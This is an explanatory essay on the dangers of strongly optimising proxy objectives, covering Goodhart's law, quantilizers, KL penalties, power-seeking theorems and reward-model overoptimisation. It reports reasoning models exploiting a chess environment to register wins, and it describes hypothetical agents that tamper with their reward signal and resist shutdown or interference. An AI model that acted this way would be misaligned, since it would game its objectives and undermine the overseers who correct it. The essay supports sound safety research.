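# Strong optimisation of a utility function: why it is dangerous, and how restricted or human-evaluated actions are meant to prevent the harm

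## Utility functions, optimisation strength and the two kinds of restriction

Strong optimisation means pursuing an objective so thoroughly that an agent finds actions hardly anyone would have found by habit or chance. AI safety researchers worry about it because the objectives people write down are incomplete. An agent that searches a little will mostly find the sort of action its designers had in mind, but one that searches very hard will find whatever scores best, which may be an action that scores well only because the designers forgot to include something in the objective. The two broad remedies researchers have proposed are to keep the agent close to what a person would plausibly do, or to replace the pursuit of outcomes with a person's judgement of each action. Explaining them requires a few definitions from decision theory and information theory.

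### The objective and what it leaves out

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, a trading agent's utility might be its profit in dollars. A plan with a 90% chance of earning $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $200,000 has an expected utility of 90,000 − 20,000 = 70,000. A plan that is certain to earn $50,000 has an expected utility of 50,000, so the agent prefers the riskier plan.

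A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat this operation, the arg max of a function from actions to scores, as the simplest model of optimisation. The model is an idealisation, because no real system can check every possible action, and Demski and Garrabrant themselves object that an agent inside its environment has no clean function from actions to outcomes. It is still useful here because it is the limit that increasingly strong search approaches.

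The trading agent comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the abstract of her paper on quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better human-like actions, she imagined a maximiser told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether this causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* reprints the passage. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the agent chooses among the plans a human trader might produce, and that one in a million of those plans would crash the market. Suppose too that the crash plans are the most profitable, because the agent bets on the fall before causing it. Each would earn the agent $50 million and do $10 billion of damage to everybody else.

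Profit is the proxy objective here, meaning the utility or reward function that somebody actually wrote down or that a system learned. The true utility is what the designers want, including everything they failed to write down, such as a working stock market. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, put the relation in one line:

U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

For an action a, U is the explicit reward, I is the implicit reward that nobody specified, and U\* is the performance the designer cares about. For nearly all of the trader's plans, I is close to zero, so ranking them by profit works well. For a crash plan, I is minus $10 billion, but the agent sees only U.

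If the firm picks one of the human trader's plans at random, the expected damage from crashes is a millionth of $10 billion, or $10,000 a plan, which the firm and its regulator might well accept. If a maximiser picks the plan instead, the expected damage is $10 billion. The plans and the objective are the same in both cases, but the maximiser puts all its probability on the one plan in a million where the objective is wrong.

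The danger extends beyond this example. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, studied a system that maximises risk-adjusted return, a standard measure of financial performance. They concluded that under mild conditions it is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, even when such strategies are a small share of those available, unless the objective makes sufficient allowance for that risk. A designer who knows what the objective omits can therefore add it, and a penalty for crashing the market would fix the trading agent as described. But the agent might then choose the next most profitable plan, which could do harm of a kind nobody thought to penalise.

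### Strength as improbability

Most of this literature measures how hard an agent searches using a definition from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in preference as the one achieved. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. Getting the second-best of eight outcomes, for example, counts as two bits, because a random pick would do at least as well a quarter of the time. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

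Yudkowsky's simplest version counts every outcome equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a follow-up from 2023, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, so optimisation strength measures how unlikely it is to do at least this well by default. The same measure works for plans. If the reference distribution is the human trader's plans, a plan that just reaches the top 1% by profit takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection, or 4.6 nats. The crash plans are in the top millionth, so reaching them takes 19.9 bits, or 13.8 nats.

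A crude way to apply selection is to draw many plans from the human trader and keep the most profitable. With 100 draws (about 7 bits), the chance of drawing at least one crash plan is about one in ten thousand. With a million draws it is 63%, and with ten million (about 23 bits) it is above 99.99%. Since the crash plans earn the most, the agent picks one whenever one is drawn. With the same objective, the agent is therefore fairly safe at 7 bits and almost certain to do harm at 23, and testing it at 7 bits would give hardly any warning.

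A known weakness of the measure is that it uses only the order of outcomes, so a plan that beats its nearest rival by a dollar gets the same number of bits as one that beats it by a billion dollars. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews attempts to account for the size of the gain, but none is satisfactory. One fails because a utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies the "bits" by ten, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed. Another measures gains relative to the worst outcome, so adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the result arbitrarily low.

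Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, raised a different objection in a comment on an earlier post, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008). He argued that the difficulty of a search depends on more than the size of the target. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger one can be practically out of reach if the space has no structure or a deceptive one. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence in bits, and Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power in the same thread: optimisation power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is doing so with an efficient use of resources. For safety, an easy search makes the problem worse, because a smooth slope towards the plans that crash the market would let even a simple search pick up 20 bits with little computation, and the crash would be just as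 severe.

The choice of reference distribution is harder to avoid. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the number of bits of optimisation depends on what counts as the default. The commenter suggested that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. Yudkowsky had similarly noticed that people aren't impressed by solutions that are obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee might never find, because they implicitly measure against human ability rather than random noise. This dependence is awkward for a general theory of optimisation, but it's closer to an opportunity for designers who want to restrict an agent, since they can choose a reference distribution whose ordinary members they trust.

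### Improbable outputs as evidence

As Yudkowsky pointed out, the number of bits also measures how surprising a result would be if no optimiser had been at work, so a highly optimised result is strong evidence that one was. Suppose a supervisor receives a trading plan without knowing who wrote it. A human trader would produce a plan this profitable once in a million tries, and a powerful search program would do so half the time. Seeing the plan multiplies the odds in favour of the program by 500,000. Even a supervisor who had thought the program a thousand times less likely than the human to be the source should now favour the program by 500 to 1.

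To be evidence of an optimiser, a result must score highly as well as be rare. Any sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, but nobody infers that a mind wanted that sequence. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* also pointed out that if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. A supervisor therefore has to ask how probable the plan is under each explanation, not only how rare it would be for a human.

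An improbable plan can still be a good one. Yudkowsky's example of a heavily optimised object is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to match. A trader who spots a harmless price discrepancy that everyone else missed may also have a one-in-a-million plan, and the firm would welcome it. Carey likewise grants that designers sometimes value the odd solutions their systems find.

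The more modest reason to be wary of such plans is that people have little experience with them. A plan's improbability reflects how strongly the proxy objective was optimised, but whether that optimisation did harm depends on how the proxy and true utility relate in that region. Traders have carried out the ordinary plans thousands of times, and somebody would have noticed if these regularly wrecked the market, whereas the one-in-a-million plan has no such record. Because an unusual plan is not necessarily harmful, any rule that steers an agent away from such plans will also lose some benefits. MIRI acknowledged this when presenting Taylor's work, saying that an agent less prone to unconventional strategies brings fewer of the benefits of very capable AI as well as fewer of the risks.

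### Measuring distance from a human

The base distribution is the reference distribution over actions to which designers tie a restricted agent. In the trading example, it is the spread of plans the human trader would produce. Nobody has that distribution written down, but designers can collect samples of what people actually did and use them to train a human model, a learned predictor of what a trusted human would do. The human model then often serves as the base distribution, which therefore includes the model's errors.

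Carey argues for using human behaviour as the reference, even though a random choice among all possible trades would be simpler. A good teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions, but must then show them in the demonstrations. The trader never told the agent to avoid harming the market, but the trader's plans almost always do avoid it, so an agent that stays near those plans picks up the same habit.

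"Near" has a standard meaning here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log ratio between the probability the agent gives its own actions and the probability the base distribution gives them. With P for the agent's distribution and B for the base distribution:

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / B(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose the human trader buys a certain share on half of all days and sells it on the other half, while the agent buys on 90% of days. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the agent behaved just like the human, and infinite if the agent ever took an action that has zero probability under the base distribution. The order of the two distributions matters, so swapping agent and human in this example gives a different result, 0.51 nats.

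KL divergence and optimisation strength are closely related. An agent that draws at random from the top 1% of the human trader's plans makes each of those plans 100 times as probable as before. The log ratio is therefore always ln 100, and the divergence is 4.6 nats, which is also the optimisation strength of a plan at the edge of the top 1%. An agent that draws only from the crash plans has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

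But KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when something important has changed. Suppose the agent copies the human trader in every respect except that it chooses a crash plan once in a thousand times, where the human would do so once in a million. The expected damage rises from $10,000 a plan to $10 million, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, roughly a sixtieth of the divergence from buying a share on 90% of days instead of 50%. A low divergence is reassuring only if the worst available action is not too bad, or if the designers also limit how far the probability of any single action may rise.

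### Two families of remedy

One family of remedies keeps the proxy objective but limits how far the agent can favour a high-scoring action, according to how likely the action is under a model of human behaviour, called the base distribution. Quantilizers draw at random from the best-scoring fraction of this distribution, while KL penalties reduce the agent's score for departing from it. MIRI illustrated the idea with a system tasked with curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness. A careless objective might give that strategy a high score. If the strategy is very improbable under the base distribution, the agent becomes less likely to adopt it, even though nobody has corrected the objective. The designers need a base distribution in which the actions the objective overrates are rare, but they need not know in advance which actions those are.

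The other family has a human judge the action. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest on reflection. The overseer is the human, or human with tools, whose judgement the agent follows. In the trading example, the agent would choose the plan it expects the head of the trading desk to rate highest after thinking it over, and a plan that earns $50 million by wrecking the market would rate very badly. Nobody has to list market crashes beforehand as something to avoid, but the head of the desk has to be able to tell from the plan that a crash would follow. If a harmful plan can look good to the overseer, the rating is itself a proxy objective, and maximising it carries the danger already described.

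The two approaches allow different plans. Restriction by probability mostly rules out harmless trades on a price discrepancy that no human would have spotted, while an overseer who understands such a plan can approve it. Restriction by probability would also allow panic selling, because human traders do it often enough that a human model assigns it quite a high probability, but an overseer with time to think would reject it.

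## Judging whether an objective is safe to maximise

Restricting an agent also rules out some harmless plans, so it makes sense to check first whether the objective is dangerous enough to justify the restriction. There are several arguments that strongly maximising an incomplete objective does harm, but they depend on different assumptions, some of which are false for particular objectives.

### Goods the objective omits

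An agent rewarded for only some of what its designers value has a reason to take resources away from the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem to this effect in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. The proxy objective depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and every attribute uses some of the resource, so once it runs out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another.

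For example, a trading firm might value two goods, its profit and the stability of the market, with its true utility being the sum of their levels. It has 32 hours of analysts' time a day to divide between them. Reaching level n of either good takes 2ⁿ hours, and levels can be negative. The agent's proxy objective is profit alone, so it gradually moves analysts over to profit.

| Hours spent on profit | Profit (proxy) | Stability | True utility |
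|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| 16.00 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 29.86 | 4.9 | 1.10 | 6.00 |
| 31.78 | 4.99 | −2.18 | 2.81 |
| 31.98 | 4.999 | −5.50 | −0.50 |

The proxy works well up to level 4. Beyond that, the agent gives up more and more stability for smaller and smaller gains in profit. Profit can never reach level 5, and true utility falls without limit as profit approaches it.

The general theorem requires that, for any level of true utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimising any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute brings true utility to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse,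 that harm is not guaranteed without the condition. In their example, the designers of a recommender system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers reward, total utility ends up lower than it started.

The theorem shows that optimisation eventually causes harm, but this might take more optimisation than any real agent achieves. How far the omitted good can fall also matters a lot. If something outside the agent's control kept stability from dropping below level 3, the agent would end with profit at 4.58 and true utility at 7.58, which is still above the initial utility of 6.81.

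The most questionable premise is that providing goods the objective omits always takes resources. A trading firm needs a working market, so an agent that maximises only profit may still protect the market. If stability makes profit easier to earn, the resource constraint no longer has the assumed form and the theorem doesn't apply. But this protection lasts only as long as the agent needs the good, so an agent that can profit by betting on a crash and then causing it would have no reason to keep the market stable afterwards.

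### Whether a better objective is the cure

Adding stability to the firm's objective works completely if there are only two goods, because the objective then omits nothing. If there are a hundred goods and the designer lists ninety-nine, the objective still omits one, which is enough to satisfy the theorem's premise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and have people reward whichever J attributes are currently the most sensitive. In the trading example, profit is the more sensitive good until both goods reach level 4, so people should reward profit alone until then and stop the agent at that point. This method is guaranteed to improve utility only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective.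 If the agent might destroy stability for no gain in profit, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. Another option is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Both options require somebody to know the levels of the omitted goods, which is hard for goods nobody has thought of.

Even a perfect objective would leave a gap between what designers want and what they get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three reasons why a trained model doesn't fully satisfy the objective used to train it. A network of a given size can represent only some functions, the training data are a finite sample of the world, and training stops short of the best available solution. The finite sample is the most serious problem, because many different rules fit the same data. A vision model may learn to recognise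 insects partly by the leaves behind them, and then fail on an insect photographed against something else. Improving the objective is still worthwhile, but a better objective isn't enough to show that the resulting agent is safe to run at full strength.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

People usually quote Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms.

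In regressional Goodhart, ordinary noise makes the proxy an imperfect correlate of true utility, so the top scorers are partly lucky. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of picking basketball players by height alone. They consider this form of Goodhart the easiest to deal with, because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with true utility but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not raise true utility. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned models that score text, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a scoring model may come to reward length. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

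Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes the agent outside the range where the proxy and true utility were related, as with the one-in-a-million plans that crash the market. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to extrapolating beyond the data and expect it to be harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour can change abruptly. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone, possibly the agent itself, to deliberately manipulate the proxy.

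These forms tend to appear in this order as optimisation grows. Noise affects even the first bit of selection. Extremal failure needs enough selection to leave the ordinary range, which took about 20 bits in the crash example. Manipulation needs an agent that understands how its performance is measured. Causal Goodhart's place in the order is the least certain, because it depends more on which actions are available than on how hard the agent searches. Padding an answer, for example, takes hardly any search.

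The 2022 study considered its models too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Models have since become strong enough, at least in simple settings. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

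The taxonomy gives a further reason to distrust tests at low optimisation strength, because they may cover only failures caused by noise, while the failures at high strength come from another mechanism. It doesn't show that any particular objective will fail.

### Selection when the error has light or heavy tails

Noise alone can be harmless or can cancel the benefit of optimisation altogether, depending on how often it takes extreme values. Suppose the proxy is U = U\* + X, where U\* is true utility and X is an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because U\* and X have the same distribution, a plan that scores s has an expected true utility of s/2, which keeps rising as the agent finds plans with higher scores. A noisier proxy lowers the fraction but doesn't stop the rise. If the error's variance is four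 times that of true utility, expected true utility is s/5.

Normal distributions are light-tailed, so extreme values quickly become very rare. The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error instead exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³, while true utility stays normal and independent of the error. One plan in 8,000 then has an error above 20, but the probability of a true utility above 20 is less than 10⁻⁸⁸. Almost every plan that scores 20 does so because of its error, so such a plan is about as good as one picked at random.

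The table gives the expected true utility of plans selected using the proxy. A random plan has an expected true utility of 0.

| Share of plans kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 90 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 940 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 7,900 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

A designer who tested both proxies by keeping the best tenth of plans would find them equally good.

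*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of true utility and heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and its tail is heavier than that of true utility by more than a linear factor, then expected true utility returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, and true utility has a finite mean and no upper limit, expected true utility grows without bound. The outcome in the heavy-tailed case depends on how the two tails compare, so a heavy-tailed error does little damage if excellent outcomes are even more common than large errors.

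The correlation between a proxy and the goal, which is what people usually measure, isn't enough to judge whether the proxy is safe to maximise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, considered a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If the proxy's error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed shape) and the goal is bounded, their rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 14% of options. If the error and the goal are both normally distributed, their formula implies that the proxy stays informative until selection reaches roughly the top one in 50 billion.

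If the proxy's error is independent of true utility, though, strong selection can at worst waste effort, because expected true utility falls no lower than the average of the plans the agent started from. That average is acceptable if the plans are a human trader's. The outcome can be worse than this only if the error depends on true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but has heavier tails where true utility is lower. Selecting on the proxy then drives expected true utility to minus infinity.

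Dependence can cause harm even without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for the case in which true utility and error are both normal but correlated. With variances a and b and covariance c, expected true utility at a high proxy threshold m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

They assume that true utility varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. If that assumption fails, the fraction can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected true utility is −m/4, so it falls as the proxy rises.

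The crash plans fit this picture better than they fit independent noise, because they earn so much by doing harm, and so the error is largest where true utility is lowest. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an informal account of the results on tails, says that independence is unrealistic, because more heavily optimised plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. It also says that training a network differs from selecting from a fixed pool. The tail results are therefore best read as showing that optimisation can fail even when the error is independent of true utility. The failure may be worse when the two are related.

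### Power as a means to most objectives

The arguments so far concern what an objective leaves out. A separate argument is that an agent can usually do better on nearly any objective if it has more options. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards.

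Suppose an agent can either let somebody shut it down or stay on and then choose one of three other end states. If the four end states get random rewards from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is optimal a quarter of the time and staying on three-quarters. With 99 other end states, staying on would be optimal 99% of the time. The actual theorem counts rearrangements of the rewards instead of drawing them at random. Of the ways to arrange four different rewards among the end states, three times as many make staying on optimal as make shutdown optimal.

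The result has several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes its state fully.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it makes no mistakes.
- The larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one, in the sense that relabelling states maps one into the other.
- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards over states.

Designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling, so the last assumption is the weak point. A designer can give shutdown a high reward, and the theorem doesn't imply that a trained agent would then resist it. "Power" here means access to many options, which needn't involve taking anything from people. The result still shifts the burden of proof, because a designer can't assume that an agent has no reason to seek power just because its objective doesn't mention it. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that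 the wider claim is contested, citing the philosopher David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, among others.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the assumption of optimality, arguing that real systems are not maximisers. A strict maximiser would have to evaluate how a rapidly growing number of possible sequences of steps would affect utility, and broad goals such as acquiring power would increase that number further. The paper concludes that such an AI is astronomically unlikely to achieve the goals that would let it exterminate humanity. However, it grants that imposing strict maximisation on an AI would invite the problem of King Midas, whose wish for gold also turned his food to gold.

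This is a fair objection to reading the theorems as predictions about existing systems, but strong optimisation is still dangerous because the harm in the earlier examples starts well before the maximum. In the two-good example, true utility declines from profit level 4 onwards, and with a heavy-tailed error, selecting one plan in 90 is already worse than selecting one in ten. The chess models weren't evaluating every sequence of steps either. The theorem on power also doesn't depend on perfect optimisation, since *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to several weaker kinds of chooser, including quantilizers.

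### Agents that intervene in their own reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a stronger conclusion from different premises. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it learns that it can raise its reward by controlling what the camera sees. From then on, it does best by keeping that control and using as many resources as will help to stop anyone from interfering.

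The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
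6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

If all six assumptions hold, a better box does not help, because the agent's goal was always the signal, not the box. Designers have the best chance of breaking the third assumption, for example with training that makes tampering unattractive to the agent, though someone would have to show that the training worked. The fifth and sixth concern very capable agents with wide freedom of action, and are plainly false of an agent that can only choose among ten approved trades. The argument also concerns agents that plan to obtain future reward, whereas a network may have learned good habits from reward during training without making such plans in use.

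### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

Maier and colleagues combine several of these points to argue for a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. In outline, they argue that training leaves a gap between the objective and the trained model, and that writing the objective down leaves another between the objective and what people want. Whether strong optimisation turns these gaps into harm depends on the tails of the error. Nobody can write true utility as a formula, so nobody can know those tails or predict the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. Passing that point may be irreversible, because capable agents have reasons to preserve themselves and resist correction. Maier and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit the model's capacity.

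Maier and colleagues call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default" and note that the results on tails cover only particular families of distributions. They state the claim about the breaking point more firmly, and the whole argument depends on it.

One step in this argument is too quick, because people can often judge an outcome without having a formula for their judgement. The head of a trading desk, for example, can rate a sample of plans without writing down what makes a plan good. Such ratings give some information about the error. Kwa and colleagues examined two learned reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, or at least consistent with light tails. This evidence is indirect because they measured the tail of the proxy, not the error, but it shows that the question can be investigated by measurement.

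Researchers have also found ways to prevent over-optimisation without knowing exactly where it begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a stopping rule based on a limit on the angle between the proxy and true reward functions, treated as vectors. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every experiment, all in small simulated environments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that an agent can improve an unknown true reward if its training penalises departure from a reference policy, measured by chi-squared divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets the strength of that penalty in proportion to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, so a perfect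 proxy needs no penalty and a correlation of 0.9 needs about 44% of the maximum.

So the claim is false if it means that nobody can ever identify a safe amount of optimisation beforehand. But these methods require a number describing how the proxy relates to true utility, and rare disasters can make that number very hard to estimate. In the trading example, suppose that ordinary plans have profits with a standard deviation of $50,000 and do no harm, while the crash plans are as rare, profitable and damaging as before. A sample of a thousand plans will almost certainly contain no crash plan, so profit and true utility will appear perfectly correlated, although their correlation over all plans is about −0.7. A designer who put the sample's correlation into the formula would apply no penalty.

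For harms of this kind, Maier and colleagues are close to right. But their remedy is then hard to apply, because leaving a safety margin before the breaking point requires at least a rough idea of where that point is. Without one, even an early stop may come too late. Limiting optimisation is still justified, but the limit needs some basis other than the proxy's record on ordinary cases. Measured curves of over-optimisation provide part of that basis when people can also score the true utility.

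### Questions to ask before maximising an objective

1. What could get much worse without lowering the score? If people can name such a good, they should find out how far it could fall, and whether anything outside the agent's control would stop it falling further.

2. Does the agent need the omitted goods in order to score well? If so, will it still need them at the end of its plan? A market that the agent is about to leave has no such protection.

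3. How strong was the optimisation in testing, and how strong will it be in use? If the agent will search much harder in use, passing the tests says little.

4. Can a plan score highly *because* it does harm? This matters more than the average error of the proxy, and people can look for it directly by examining the highest-scoring plans they can find, including ones no human would propose.

5. Is there a limit on how much score an error can contribute? Capping the profit that counts towards the trading agent's score at an ordinary good day's earnings would remove the advantage of a crash, although the agent might still cause one to reach the cap.

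6. Can the agent affect the people, sensors or software that produce its score? If it can, and it plans ahead, a more accurate score doesn't remove the problem.

7. Who can change the objective or stop the agent, and would they notice the harm in time? An objective that is tolerable with a daily review may be unsafe for an agent that can finish the job in an hour.

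## Measuring when further optimisation starts to do harm

The most direct way to find out how far a system can optimise an objective before it starts to do harm is to try it on a small scale. Testers need a better measure of true utility than the proxy, but this measure can be slow or expensive because they use it only for testing. They let the system optimise the proxy a little at a time and check whether the better measure keeps rising too. The aim is to find where over-optimisation begins, which is the point where true utility starts to fall while the proxy score still rises.

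### How to draw the curve

1. Choose the better measure and hide it from the optimiser. It might be ratings by experts with plenty of time, tests the system has never seen, or a much larger scoring model.
2. Run the system before any optimisation and score its outputs on both measures. The unoptimised system serves as the base distribution.
3. Increase the optimisation in steps. In best-of-n selection, where a system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, this means raising n. In training, it means saving a copy of the model at intervals.
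4. At each step, collect new outputs, score them on both measures, and estimate their KL divergence from the base distribution.
5. Plot both scores against the divergence and find where the better measure peaks.
6. Test the chosen stopping point on new cases. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually partly lucky, and people who keep consulting the better measure gradually start optimising for it as well.

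Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A system has five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs but badly overrates D and E, which are rare. Under best-of-n, the system returns A, B or C only if all n draws come from those three, which has a probability of 0.96ⁿ. The same reasoning gives the probability of each output, and therefore the average scores and the divergence:

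| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 2.95 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 4.17 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 5.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The true score peaks at eight draws, when the system returns C, the best output, 55% of the time. With 64 draws it mostly returns D, and with 256 it mostly returns E. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who saw only that column would have no reason to stop adding draws.

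### Fitted curves for selection and training

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the standard version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Measuring over-optimisation with real people would have taken too many ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

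They used both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation erodes the gain. The initial model's score is set to zero.

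For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score is d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches 4 nats when n is about 150. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the true score is back to 0, although reaching that divergence would take about 24 million draws.

A modest error in β does little harm here. An estimate of 0.2 would put the peak at 6.25 nats and lead someone to use about 1,400 draws instead of 150, but the true score would still be 0.94. The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to locate because it lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

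Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxies and more training data both reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty during training had much the same effect as stopping early, although this result might depend on the training settings.

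Retraining the proxy on new labels during optimisation should also help. If people divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each, the reinforcement learning formula adds βd ln k to the true score, which then peaks at k times the original distance. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. They did not test the result and expected it to fail once the rounds become too short.

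A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because training can change a model in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A firm that finds a peak at 4 nats using best-of-n therefore has to measure a new curve before it trains a model on the same proxy.

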